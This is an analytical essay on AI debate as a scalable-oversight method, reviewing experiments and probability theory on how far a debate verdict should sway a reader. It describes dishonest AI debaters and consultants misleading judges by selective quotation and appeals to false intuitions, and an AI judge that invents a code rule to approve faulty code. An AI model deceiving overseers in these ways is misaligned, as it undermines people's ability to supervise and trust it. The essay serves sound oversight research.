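# When is an AI debate transcript good evidence? Experimental results and formal justification

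## What AI debate is, and what has to be justified

AI debate is a method for getting reliable answers from AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people supervising them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable AI model, picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

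Researchers have mostly asked whether debate makes judges more accurate and whether AI systems trained on it give better answers. But someone reading the transcript of a single debate wants to know whether to believe the side that won. Good results on the researchers' questions help her decide, but she needs several further steps to get from those results to a justified belief.

### The debate game

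Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two agents see a question and each states an answer. The agents then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won. The judge's instructions can be as simple as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain is the other's loss, so each agent does best by maximising its own chance of winning. In this version, the agents choose which answers to defend, and both may choose the same one.

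"AI Safety via Debate" uses a question about where to go on holiday as its running example. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Given only these answers, the judge would probably choose Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one agent resigns because it no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind. The debate leaves out other considerations, such as Bali's beaches and Alaska's pleasant summer. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii partway through, she loses because Bob has already beaten her original answer.

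A debate therefore follows one path through an enormous tree of possible points and counterpoints. The full justification for the correct answer is the whole tree, which no judge could read. Irving and colleagues argue that a single path is evidence about the whole tree if the opponents who chose it are strong enough. They compare the judge to an amateur watching two Go professionals play one game. She can't evaluate the moves, but she can tell that the winner is probably the better player.

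Irving and colleagues base the proposal on what they call their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They do not say that they have established this. They consider it an empirical question whether the claim holds in a particular setting, and they spend much of the paper on ways it could fail. Judges may believe whatever they already wanted to hear, or may be unable to follow the steps. Training could also cycle, with both agents becoming honest, forgetting how to expose a lie, and then losing to a liar. The paper contains a theorem about what perfect debaters could settle before a simple mechanical judge, but they present it as an analogy.

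### Protocols, transcripts and consultancy

A debate protocol is the set of rules for who speaks when, what each side sees, how the judge decides and what reward the winner gets. The transcript is the written record that the judge reads. The verdict is the judge's decision on which side is right, and in some protocols the judge gives it as a probability.

Debate protocols vary widely. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) mostly used human debaters, who had read a science fiction story that the judge had not. One debater was assigned the correct answer to a question about the story and the other an incorrect one, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of the same AI model each made three statements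 of at most about 100 words. They wrote simultaneously within each round, and the judge read the finished transcript. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one AI player solved a mathematics problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker AI model judged.

These differences affect what a reader can infer. Kenton and colleagues tried two sets of instructions for their critic. One told it to confirm correct solutions and object only to flaws that mattered, and the other told it to present the strongest case against the solution whatever its merits. If the critics simply followed their instructions, an objection from the first would itself be some evidence of a mistake, but the second would object either way, so only the content of its objection could count as evidence. Training complicates this, since both critics were rewarded for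 winning. A reader who doesn't know which instructions the critic had can't tell how much weight to give its objection.

The usual comparison condition is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. A single expert argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions, but no opponent replies. In the holiday example, Bob would argue for Bali and nobody would mention the passport. Michael and colleagues gave the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so the judge started with an even chance that the consultant was right. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) kept this balance by running every consultancy twice, once for the correct answer and once for the incorrect one.

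Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is also in much the same position as the judge of a consultancy. The resemblance is limited, because a deployed model may well be right more than half the time.

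### Credence, likelihood ratio and equilibrium

A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is as likely as not has a credence of 50% in rain. Bayes' rule states how credences should change with evidence, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a wet umbrella in the hall is four times as probable on a rainy day as on a dry one, the ratio is 4. Seeing the umbrella then raises even odds on rain to 4 to 1, a credence of 80%.

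Kovařík and Carey (2019) build one of the models in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* on this rule. They take logarithms to turn the multiplication into addition. If the arguments are independent of one another once the truth is fixed, the judge's final log-odds are her starting log-odds plus a positive or negative term for each argument. The judge in this model updates as if nobody had chosen the arguments strategically, which the authors note is a simplification.

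The odds form also shows how far a reader should update on a verdict, given the judges' accuracy in tests. Suppose judges reach the right verdict in 80% of test debates, whichever answer is correct. A verdict for answer A is then four times as probable when A is right as when it is wrong, so a reader who began at even odds should move to 80%. But a reader who had good reasons to give A only a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to 4 to 9, about 31%, and still think A is probably wrong. Experimenters often start their judges near even odds on purpose, but questions outside the laboratory aren't balanced that way. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's opening credence was between 45% and 55%.

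The likelihood ratio of 4 is also an average over the tested debates, so it applies to a new debate only if that debate resembles them. The reader has the transcript as well as the verdict. The transcript may contain a decisive quotation, or a weak reply where a strong one was available, so its own likelihood ratio could be far above or below 4.

In game theory, an equilibrium between two players is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Suppose two agents debate where to go on holiday, the debate ends once both have answered, and the judge can correctly rank any two destinations. If both agents name the best destination, neither gains by switching, because a worse destination loses. Irving and colleagues hope that, if their central claim is true, both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible in every equilibrium of the debate game. Kovařík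 and Carey formalize this kind of hope. They call a debate truth-promoting if the winning answer is exactly correct under every equilibrium, and they define a looser version that allows a fixed margin of error.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

One claim about debate is that judges scored well in tests. This is a claim about how often judges chose correctly, so establishing it requires an answer key, meaning an independent record of the correct answers. Carro and colleagues, for example, report that human judges chose correctly 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards.

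Another claim is that the honest side can win in an idealised game. Theorists prove this from assumptions about the judge and about what the debaters can compute. The result concerns which strategies exist and doesn't establish what any actual pair of AI systems did.

For someone holding a debate transcript, the claim that matters is that a person who reads that particular transcript should now believe the winner.

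Any of these can be true when another is false. The reader who began at 10% should still doubt the winner even though the judges scored well. There may be an honest strategy that the debaters she is reading never learned. And if a debate ends with a quotation that she looks up and finds accurate and decisive, she should believe the winner even without a theorem or any knowledge of how judges did in tests.

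Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI who had run debates between human players, broadly agreed in an interview with Daniel Filan (2021) that the idea is to learn the answer by reading the transcript. But she said that a debate run just once would give no particular reason to believe its answer, and that the debates are there to supply a training signal. When one side seems to have won, that is evidence for its answer only if the opponent played reasonably and raised the relevant criticisms. Readers can't tell from the transcript alone whether this happened, because it doesn't show the criticisms that nobody made.

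### Epistemically productive transcripts

A set of debate transcripts is epistemically productive if a reader who updates on them in a specified way ends up, on average, with more accurate credences than she would have had without them. Whether a set is productive therefore depends on how the reader updates as well as on the transcripts. Because the average is taken over many debates of a specified kind, a single transcript from a productive set can still mislead.

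Michael and colleagues measured accuracy by scoring each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the credence she assigned to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. This measure is suitable because a judge maximises her expected score by reporting what she believes.

Whether debate transcripts help a reader depends on how far she changes her mind in response, as well as on the transcripts themselves. A reader who stays at 50% scores −1 whichever answer is correct. If she always moves to 80% for the winner, she scores about −0.32 when the winner is right and −2.32 when it is wrong, so winners must be right about 66% of the time for her to break even. If they are right 60% of the time, the transcripts are epistemically productive for a reader who moves to 60% but harmful to one who moves to 80%, even though both read the same debates and consider the verdicts better than chance.

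### Evidence for a reader, or reward for a model

A verdict can serve as a training reward without anyone having to believe it. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the AI judge voted eight times on each exchange. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25, apart from penalties for length and format, and the training algorithm adjusted the model accordingly. They used the answer key only to measure the results, not in debate training. Random error in such a reward does limited damage because training averages over many debates. Systematic error is worse because the model can learn to exploit it. A reader with a single transcript is exposed to both kinds of error, with no averaging to reduce the random kind.

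In the original proposal, Irving and colleagues write that once training is over, it is enough to take the agents' answers and skip the debate. Irving described three options in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). One can accept the trained agent's opening answer. One can have the system play, say, a thousand debates against itself, judged by a model that predicts human judgement, and take the answer that emerges. Or one can judge a few debates oneself, to see the reasons as well as the answer. A person uses a transcript as evidence only in the third case. Irving added that getting from human verdicts to trustworthy agents involves "large assumptions".

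*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) evaluates debate more as a way of labelling answers for reward than as help for a human reader. Success at labelling is relevant to a reader because better training should produce better debaters, but it doesn't establish how confident she should be in an answer after reading a particular debate.

### What has to be shown

Suppose that judges have scored well in tests, and that someone wants to conclude that a reader should believe the winner of a new debate. Where the reader can check the decisive point for herself, she can lean on that check and needs less of what follows. Otherwise the argument needs all of these:

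1. A measured gain: judges who read debates do better than they would have done without them, and better than judges in consultancies.
2. An account of how an argument can be evidence, given that many arguments contain no new facts, only steps that the reader could in principle have taken alone.
3. A correction for selection, because debaters choose what to say in order to win.
4. A winning honest strategy: a way of arguing only for the correct answer that succeeds against any opponent.
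5. Findable flaws: when an argument is false, the opposing debater can locate the mistake with the time and computing power it has.
6. Bounded judge error: the judge's mistakes are too few, or too hard to predict, for a dishonest debater to win by them.
7. Training that reaches the honest strategy, and doesn't settle on some other way of winning.
8. Transfer to new questions, including those for which nobody has an answer key.

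## Measuring what a judge gains from a debate

Debates produce a gain if judges do better after reading them than they would have otherwise. To measure this, researchers choose what the judge does in the comparison condition, who picks the sides, what the judge can see and how to score the verdicts. These choices strongly affect the measured gain. In one 2026 experiment, changing the judge reduced it by three quarters, even though the debates stayed the same.

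### Comparisons and sides

The simplest comparison is the judge alone, who sees the question and the candidate answers and picks one. For a question about a document, researchers can run this with or without the document. A judge who hasn't read it can often do little better than guess, so nearly any help looks like a gain. A judge who has read it may not need debaters at all. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran both versions. (Zachary Kenton also led the 2026 experiments on reward hacking.)

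Consultancy is an easy comparison to beat because the consultant's side is chosen at random, so the judge hears a case for the right answer only half the time, whereas a debate judge always hears one. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) that a win over consultancy therefore shows little more than the value of always hearing both sides.

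Open consultancy, which Fabien Roger proposed in 2024, lets the consultant argue for the answer it believes. This is closer to how people use chatbots, and it is harder to beat on accuracy because a capable consultant is usually right. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the consultant chose the correct answer on 88% of questions about documents, 84% of those without a document and 71% of those with images. A judge who always agreed with it would have scored the same. The real judges came close to always agreeing, since the consultant convinced them about as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

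The same experiments included open debate, in which one debater defends the answer that the model would give if asked directly and the other opposes it. Compared with open consultancy, judges did slightly worse when the first debater had chosen correctly and much better when it had chosen wrongly. On the questions about documents, open consultancy gave higher accuracy overall because wrong choices were rare. It may therefore suit someone who mostly wants right answers from a model that is usually right, but open debate is the better choice for catching that model's mistakes.

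Researchers also need a judge who knows less than the debaters. Many use information asymmetry, which means the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot. The debaters can show the judge short quotations, which software has matched against the original. Other researchers let everyone see the same material and use a weaker AI model as the judge. In a third approach, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave some of their debaters a calculator.

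### Scores

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the answer key. It works well when the judge chooses between a right and a wrong answer shown in random order, but it can overstate the skill of a judge who assesses single answers. If an AI system solves 74 out of 100 problems and the judge has to say whether each solution is correct, she can get 74% accuracy by approving all of them, without catching any mistakes.

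Macro-F1 penalises this. For the verdict "correct", count the correct solutions that the judge approved (hits), the correct ones she rejected (misses) and the wrong ones she approved (false alarms). Then

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

The verdict "incorrect" has its own F1, calculated with the roles of the two verdicts reversed, and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores. The judge who approves everything gets an F1 of 0.85 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so her macro-F1 is about 0.43.

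Accuracy and macro-F1 don't depend on how sure the judge was. Michael and colleagues used a logarithmic score, which depends on her credence, and their results show that it can lead to a very different conclusion than accuracy.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues reject judge accuracy for another reason. They imagine a procedure, OpenTrust, in which an AI system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models mostly answer truthfully. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore give very high judge accuracy even though the judge does no oversight.

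Their alternative is the agent score difference, which compares what an AI system earns by arguing for the true answer with what it earns by arguing for the false one:

agent score difference = log(credence in the true answer after an AI argues for it) − log(credence in the false answer after an AI argues for it)

The two credences come from separate runs, so they don't have to add up to 100%. If the judge ends at 80% for the true answer in one run and at 60% for the false answer in the other, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29. Under OpenTrust both credences are 100%, so the difference is zero and lying is rewarded as much as telling the truth.

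Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested a squared-error version of the measure, which runs from −2 to 2, on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the judge alone 1.24, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. A single argument with no questions from the judge scored 1.23, and they conclude that talking to the consultant made this judge easier to manipulate. That may be right, but they also gave the consultants different instructions, telling them it did not matter whether their arguments were correct. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the conversation from that of the instructions.

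The agent score difference measures an incentive, whereas a reader wants to know what to believe. But in the important case where two copies of a model write simultaneously, it is also a score of the judge's credences, because the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater is being scored. The figures above then correspond to an average credence in the correct answer of about 81% for the judge alone and 85% after a simultaneous debate, a modest gain on a small test.

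OpenTrust should still worry a reader because high accuracy can come from the honesty of the AI systems tested rather than from the debate. In that case, the debate would not protect her once a system tried to mislead her. Researchers can address this by ordering one side to defend the wrong answer, but this works only to the extent that the model lies competently when told to.

### Results before 2025

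The earliest result comes from a 2018 experiment by Irving and colleagues that involved no language. Two agents competed to convince an image classifier that could see only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. The agents could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't fake them. The competition raised the classifier's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2% with four pixels, and from 59.4% to 88.9% with six.

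The first tests with people and written arguments found no significant improvement in judges' accuracy. Kenton and colleagues describe two 2022 studies by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, which used QuALITY, a collection of difficult reading-comprehension questions about long texts. People wrote the arguments and other people judged them, over one turn in one study and two turns in the other.

Michael and colleagues used QuALITY again in 2023 and got a positive result. Twelve of their nineteen participants came from New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 argued in place of the humans, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, and the researchers detected no difference.

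GPT-4 debated poorly, repeating quotations it had already given and seldom engaging with its opponent. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when an AI consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human consultants, by comparison, fooled the judge 40% of the time. So the lack of a difference with GPT-4 is weak evidence about better debaters, and the good result with people may depend on their skill.

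Measured by logarithmic score, the human debates were epistemically productive for their judges, but the human consultancies were not. Judges of the debates averaged −0.89, slightly better than the −1 they would have scored by staying at 50% and stopping at once. Judges of the consultancies averaged −1.24, and the penalty for length accounts for at most about 0.2 of that. They were right 74% of the time, but they lost so much on the cases where they were confident and wrong that they would have scored better by ignoring the consultant.

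Even in the debates, judges were overconfident when they gave an answer a credence of 95% or more, since they were right only 88% of the time. For a judge who started at even odds, a credence of 95% or more implies evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 19, but a success rate of 88% corresponds to a ratio of about 7.

AI debaters did better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024). Khan and colleagues also used QuALITY stories and hid them from the judge. AI judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 48% without one, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60%. These were the largest gains yet reported for written debates, but they are measured against a judge who has seen neither the story nor a debate and can hardly do better than chance.

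Kenton and colleagues then tested whether debate would also help judges on other questions. They took 128 questions from each of nine collections and had Gemini 1.5 Pro debate them before four AI judges. On questions about documents, all the judges except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with a debate than with neither a debate nor the document. But every judge did best when it read the document itself.

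On questions with no hidden document, such as school mathematics, logic and general knowledge, debate beat consultancy, but the results were mixed when compared with the judge answering alone. GPT-3.5 gained from debate (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1), and Gemma 7B did worse, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. The researchers discount the last two results on the grounds that Gemma was too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. Only the other two judges resemble the situation debate is meant for, and one of them made a small gain.

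They also read 24 debates in which their strongest judge chose wrongly. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in eleven of those the judge had made a logical error. In many of them the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the winner's argument, but the judge had failed to use that point.

### Finding a passage and checking an answer

Results from before 2025 suggest that debate can help a judge in two ways. A debater can give the judge a decisive passage from a source the judge can't see. If the judge can already see everything, a debater can only point out something the judge could have found, such as a wrong step in a proof.

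A quotation is new evidence in the ordinary sense because the software confirms that the words appear in the story, so the judge learns a fact even if she ignores what the debater says. According to Kenton and colleagues, the experiments of Khan and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit to judges came from the quotations. AI judges who received only the quotations did better than those who also received the arguments.

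In the human debates, however, judges did better than in consultancies while seeing less of the story. Consultants quoted more of it per round than debaters did, and over a whole session they revealed 5.8% of it, against 3.5% in debates. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more believable when an informed opponent has had the chance to refute it and hasn't, so debaters don't need to support everything with a quotation. It also matters which passages are quoted, since a dishonest consultant can quote accurately and leave out the evidence that decides the question. Michael and colleagues attribute 52% of the mistaken verdicts in consultancies to judges who could not get the key evidence from such a consultant.

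Which results are relevant therefore depends on whether the judge can see all the material herself. A lawyer who relies on two AI systems to search a million documents is like the judge who couldn't read the story, so the larger gains are relevant to her. A programmer with proposed code on her screen is like the judge who can see the whole problem. The tests with hidden stories provide little evidence about her case, and until 2026 the evidence from tests that resemble it was weak.

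### Five pairings in 2026

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, tests this second kind of help directly. The judge sees the complete problem and a proposed answer, and decides whether the answer is correct. The problems are 976 programming problems with hidden tests and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples and produce an exact grid of colours.

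One AI model, the proposer, writes a solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads it and says whether it agrees. Both then write two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judges. The critic doesn't have to object, and both can win if the solution is correct and the critic says so. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the same proposer defends the same kind of solution without a critic. The researchers also ran shortened versions in which the judge sees only the solution, or only the solution and the critic's opening.

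| Debater / judge | Problems | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy | Judge did its own checking: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | programming | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | programming | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
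| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairings that gained, the judges improved mostly by approving fewer wrong solutions. Compared with consultancy, the share of all verdicts that approved a wrong solution fell by between 7 and 10 percentage points, while wrongful rejections barely changed. On the programming problems, a second consultant, who wrote and defended a separate solution, didn't produce the same gain, so the extra computing power alone doesn't seem to explain the critic's benefit.

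Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer, and when the judge treats what the critic says as a claim to check. Where debate failed, the critic was slightly worse than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones for gpt-oss, and only 0.7 points better for the smaller Qwen pairing. These judges also checked less for themselves after a critic had spoken, and summarised its opinion as if it were a witness's testimony.

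Two of the transcripts show the difference. In one programming problem, the program has to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The proposer's code rejected any s below n, although the smallest achievable sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the Qwen judge worked through the sample cases and approved the code. When a critic explained the correct minimum, the judge made up a new test case, traced the code and found that its answer was wrong.

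In the other, the gpt-oss critic correctly warned that the code would fail when the input was 0, printing 4 instead of 1. The judge wrote out a table in which it claimed that the code had a special rule for 0 and would print 1. The code had no such rule, but the judge still approved it with 99% confidence.

The same models classified solutions better than they solved problems in every pairing, including the two that gained nothing. So the simpler explanation for the split, that checking a solution is easier than writing one, can't predict when debate will help.

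The two-part condition is still a hypothesis, though it is plausible and fits the older finding about judges who overlooked a correctly identified flaw. Elasky and colleagues identified it from the same five pairings that support it, and both parts failed in the same two pairings, so the results can't show whether one part would be enough. The figures for checking come from Claude Opus's labels of the judges' reasoning, and no person has yet verified a sample of those labels.

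The size of the gain also depends heavily on the judge. When the 122B model replaced the 35B model as judge of the larger Qwen pairing's programming debates, the gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Debate scores barely changed (macro-F1 of 0.83 with the smaller judge and 0.84 with the larger), but consultancy scores rose from 0.69 to 0.81. Giving the smaller judge simpler instructions also raised its consultancy score and cut the gain to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the more reliable estimate. With both the larger judge and the simpler instructions, the gain fell to 1.9 points and was no longer significant.

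So a gain over consultancy can be large because the judge did badly in the consultancies. A reader with a debate transcript cares more about the reliability of verdicts after a debate, which hardly changed in this experiment.

The rebuttals added nothing measurable. On the three pairings that showed a gain, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening gave the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Neither Khan and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues found a benefit from extra rounds. These results fit poorly with the original idea of debate, in which each reply exposes a flaw in the previous one. The problems may have been too easy to need a long exchange, or the models may not have learned to use one. The result also doesn't cover debaters trained on rebuttals. For now, a long exchange between models that weren't trained to debate shouldn't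 make a reader more confident than a solution with one good critique would.

### What an accuracy figure is worth to a reader

The AI judges in Khan and colleagues' study were right 76% of the time, so by the odds rule their verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 3.2. That raises a reader's credence from 50% to 76%, but from 10% to only 26%. A judge would have to be right about 97% of the time to raise a credence of 10% to 76%.

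This calculation assumes symmetric errors, meaning that the judge is equally accurate whichever answer is correct. If researchers assign the two sides at random and shuffle their order, errors in favour of "answer A" and "answer B" should roughly balance out across the test, but they may not within a single debate. Kenton and colleagues found that judges often preferred an answer because of its position, and more so in debates than in the other conditions.

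When a judge approves or rejects a single solution, there is no reason to expect symmetry at all. For the larger Qwen pairing, Elasky and colleagues report enough detail to work out the ratios separately. About 73.7% of the proposed solutions were correct. After a debate, 8.7% of all verdicts approved a wrong solution and 3.4% rejected a correct one. The judge therefore approved about 95% of correct solutions and 33% of wrong ones:

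- likelihood ratio of an approval: 0.954 / 0.331 ≈ 2.9 in favour of the solution
- likelihood ratio of a rejection: 0.669 / 0.046 ≈ 14.5 against it

The judge was right 87.9% of the time. Someone who assumed symmetric errors would use a likelihood ratio of 7.3 for both verdicts, which is two and a half times the correct ratio for an approval and half the correct ratio for a rejection. A reader who starts from even odds should be about 74% confident that an approved solution is correct and about 6% confident that a rejected one is.

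The same method shows what the critic contributed. For this pairing, an approval after a consultancy had a ratio of only about 1.6. For gpt-oss, where debate made no significant difference, the ratio was about 2.2 after a consultancy and 2.3 after a debate, so the longer debate transcripts gave readers practically no more reason to believe the solution.

The calculation also assumes that the information behind the reader's starting credence is unrelated to how accurate the judge is likely to be, which is often false. In 29% of the mistaken debate verdicts that Michael and colleagues analysed, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition of the judge. If this is common, a verdict for the answer that sounds right is weaker evidence than the average suggests, and a verdict for the surprising answer may be stronger. If the judge shares the reader's information, the reader would also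 count it twice, once in her starting credence and again through the verdict. Test judges mostly avoid this double counting if they begin near even odds, but not if they have strong opinions of their own.

The answer key also has to be right. In earlier experiments by Elasky and Nakasako on BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 programming tasks, debate seemed to do serious harm. Judges approved 90% of the solutions marked wrong after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers traced this to faults in the tasks. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including the first and last day. For 1 to 10 January that means ten entries, but the tests required nine. Both debaters produced ten, the judge approved, and the answer key recorded a mistake. An automated review flagged problems in 57% of the tasks. The reading-comprehension questions were better,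 but Michael and colleagues estimate from their debaters' comments that even an ideal judge would have matched the key only about 92.5% of the time.

A positive result therefore gives a rate for only one kind of question, one judge and one kind of debater. A reader can use the ratio of 2.9 for an approval if the larger Qwen model has proposed and criticised a solution to a similar programming problem and the 35B model has judged it. A different judge, a question about medicine, trained debaters or a wider gap in ability between debaters and judge would each require a new measurement.

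Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's advantage on a small labelled sample of the questions one cares about before using debate on them. The same sample could supply the likelihood ratios, but a small one leaves them very uncertain. Suppose someone checks 100 solutions with the larger Qwen pairing, 26 of them are wrong, and the judge approves about a third of those 26. The true share of wrong solutions that the judge approves could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 51%, so an approval might have a likelihood ratio as low as 1.9 or as high as 6.4. Starting from even odds, an approval would raise one's credence that the solution is right to somewhere between 65% and 86%.

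## Explaining how an argument can be evidence at all

Given unlimited time, the Qwen judge could have worked out for itself everything it learned from the critic's explanation of why the tree-building program was wrong. The likelihood ratios measured over many debates show that transcripts like this one can be informative, but they don't explain how a reader can rationally change her mind because of one. Under the usual assumptions of probability theory she can't, because those assumptions imply that she already knows everything that follows logically from what she knows.

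### A judge who has not done the multiplication

Suppose two AI systems debate whether 8,051 is prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself. The judge doesn't know, but about 22% of odd numbers of that size are prime, so she starts with a credence of 22% that it is. One debater then writes that 8,051 = 83 × 97. She multiplies the two numbers, gets 8,051, and lowers her credence to zero.

Her reaction seems obviously right, but in standard probability theory her mistake was to start at 22%. The theory requires her credences to be coherent, which means that no set of bets at odds she considers fair would lose her money in every possible state of the world. Since 83 × 97 equals 8,051 in every possible state, a bet that 8,051 is prime always loses, so a coherent reasoner gives that claim zero credence. Such a reasoner is logically omniscient, meaning that she already knows every logical consequence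 of what she believes. Neither the factorisation nor any other deduction can change her credences, because learning something that already had probability 1 has no effect on them.

The philosopher Daniel Garber thought this demand was absurd. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), he wrote that not knowing the smallest prime above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

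### Good's theorem and the judge

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a Bayesian's decision. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds forerunners of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

The proof compares two ways of deciding. If e stands for a possible result of looking at the evidence, and a for an available act, then

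value of deciding now = max over a of [ Σ P(e) × expected utility of a given e ]

value of looking first = Σ P(e) × [ max over a of expected utility of a given e ]

Someone who looks before deciding can choose the best act for each possible result instead of one act for all of them, so she does at least as well as someone who decides now. She does strictly better if some result with a positive probability would change her choice.

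The primes show how large the gain can be. There are 500 odd numbers between 7,500 and 8,500, and 109 of them are prime. A judge who knows only that her number is one of the 500 should say "not prime", and she will be right 78% of the time. Now suppose she can find out without effort whether any prime below 83 divides it. One does for 388 of the numbers, so those aren't prime. She should switch to "prime" for the remaining 112, since 109 of them are prime. She will then be right on 497 of the 500 numbers, or 99.4%.

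The number 8,051 is one of the three exceptions. A debater can truthfully tell the judge that no prime below 83 divides it. If the judge treats this as the result of a routine test and ignores why the debater chose to report it, her credence that 8,051 is prime rises from 22% to 97%. She abandons a correct verdict without making any error in her reasoning. Good's theorem is about what she should expect, by her own credences, before she looks. It doesn't guarantee that any particular transcript will bring her closer to the truth.

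The theorem also has conditions. Looking at the evidence must use up nothing the reasoner values, and must not affect the facts on which her decision depends. She must choose acts by expected utility, have coherent credences about what she might see, and update by conditionalisation, which means adopting the credences she previously held conditional on what she has now learned. Schwarz writes in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that without such conditions the conclusion is "clearly false".

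A debate judge meets some of these conditions. Her decision to read a debate doesn't affect whether 8,051 is prime. Reading takes time, but she can subtract the value of that time from the benefit. Conditionalising is harder for her, as the overconfident judges in Michael and colleagues' human debates showed. A judge who expects a debate to make her overconfident may have a good reason to refuse the transcript, even if reading it would take no time.

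Her lack of logical omniscience is a more basic problem. If she were logically omniscient, she would already know the result of any purely deductive argument, so the gain in Good's theorem would be zero. Since she isn't, the theorem doesn't apply to her until someone explains what coherence requires of a person who is unsure about arithmetic.

Good's condition that she becomes certain of what she learns is easier to relax. Suppose she multiplies 83 by 97 in her head and is only 95% sure of the product. Under a rule proposed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, she averages the credence she would have if the product were right (zero) and the credence she would have if it were wrong (roughly 22%). Weighting these by 95% and 5% gives her a credence of about 1%. Graves (1989) proved in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* that Good's result also holds for someone who updates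 this way.

### Credences in logical facts

In 1967, Ian Hacking proposed a repair that makes what counts as possible depend on what a person knows. On his view, the judge has to be certain of a logical truth only once she knows it, so a credence of 22% is reasonable until she does the multiplication. Garber worried that tying coherence to a person's logical knowledge would leave too little mathematical structure. He wanted the judge's credences to obey the ordinary laws of probability throughout.

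Garber was responding to a puzzle about science raised by the philosopher Clark Glymour. In 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravity on the grounds that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the anomaly for more than half a century, so its probability was already 1, and conditionalising on it couldn't have raised Einstein's confidence in the theory. Garber answered that Einstein had learned that his theory entailed the anomaly. Similarly, a programmer reading a critic's objection already has the code on her screen, but she may learn something that follows from it.

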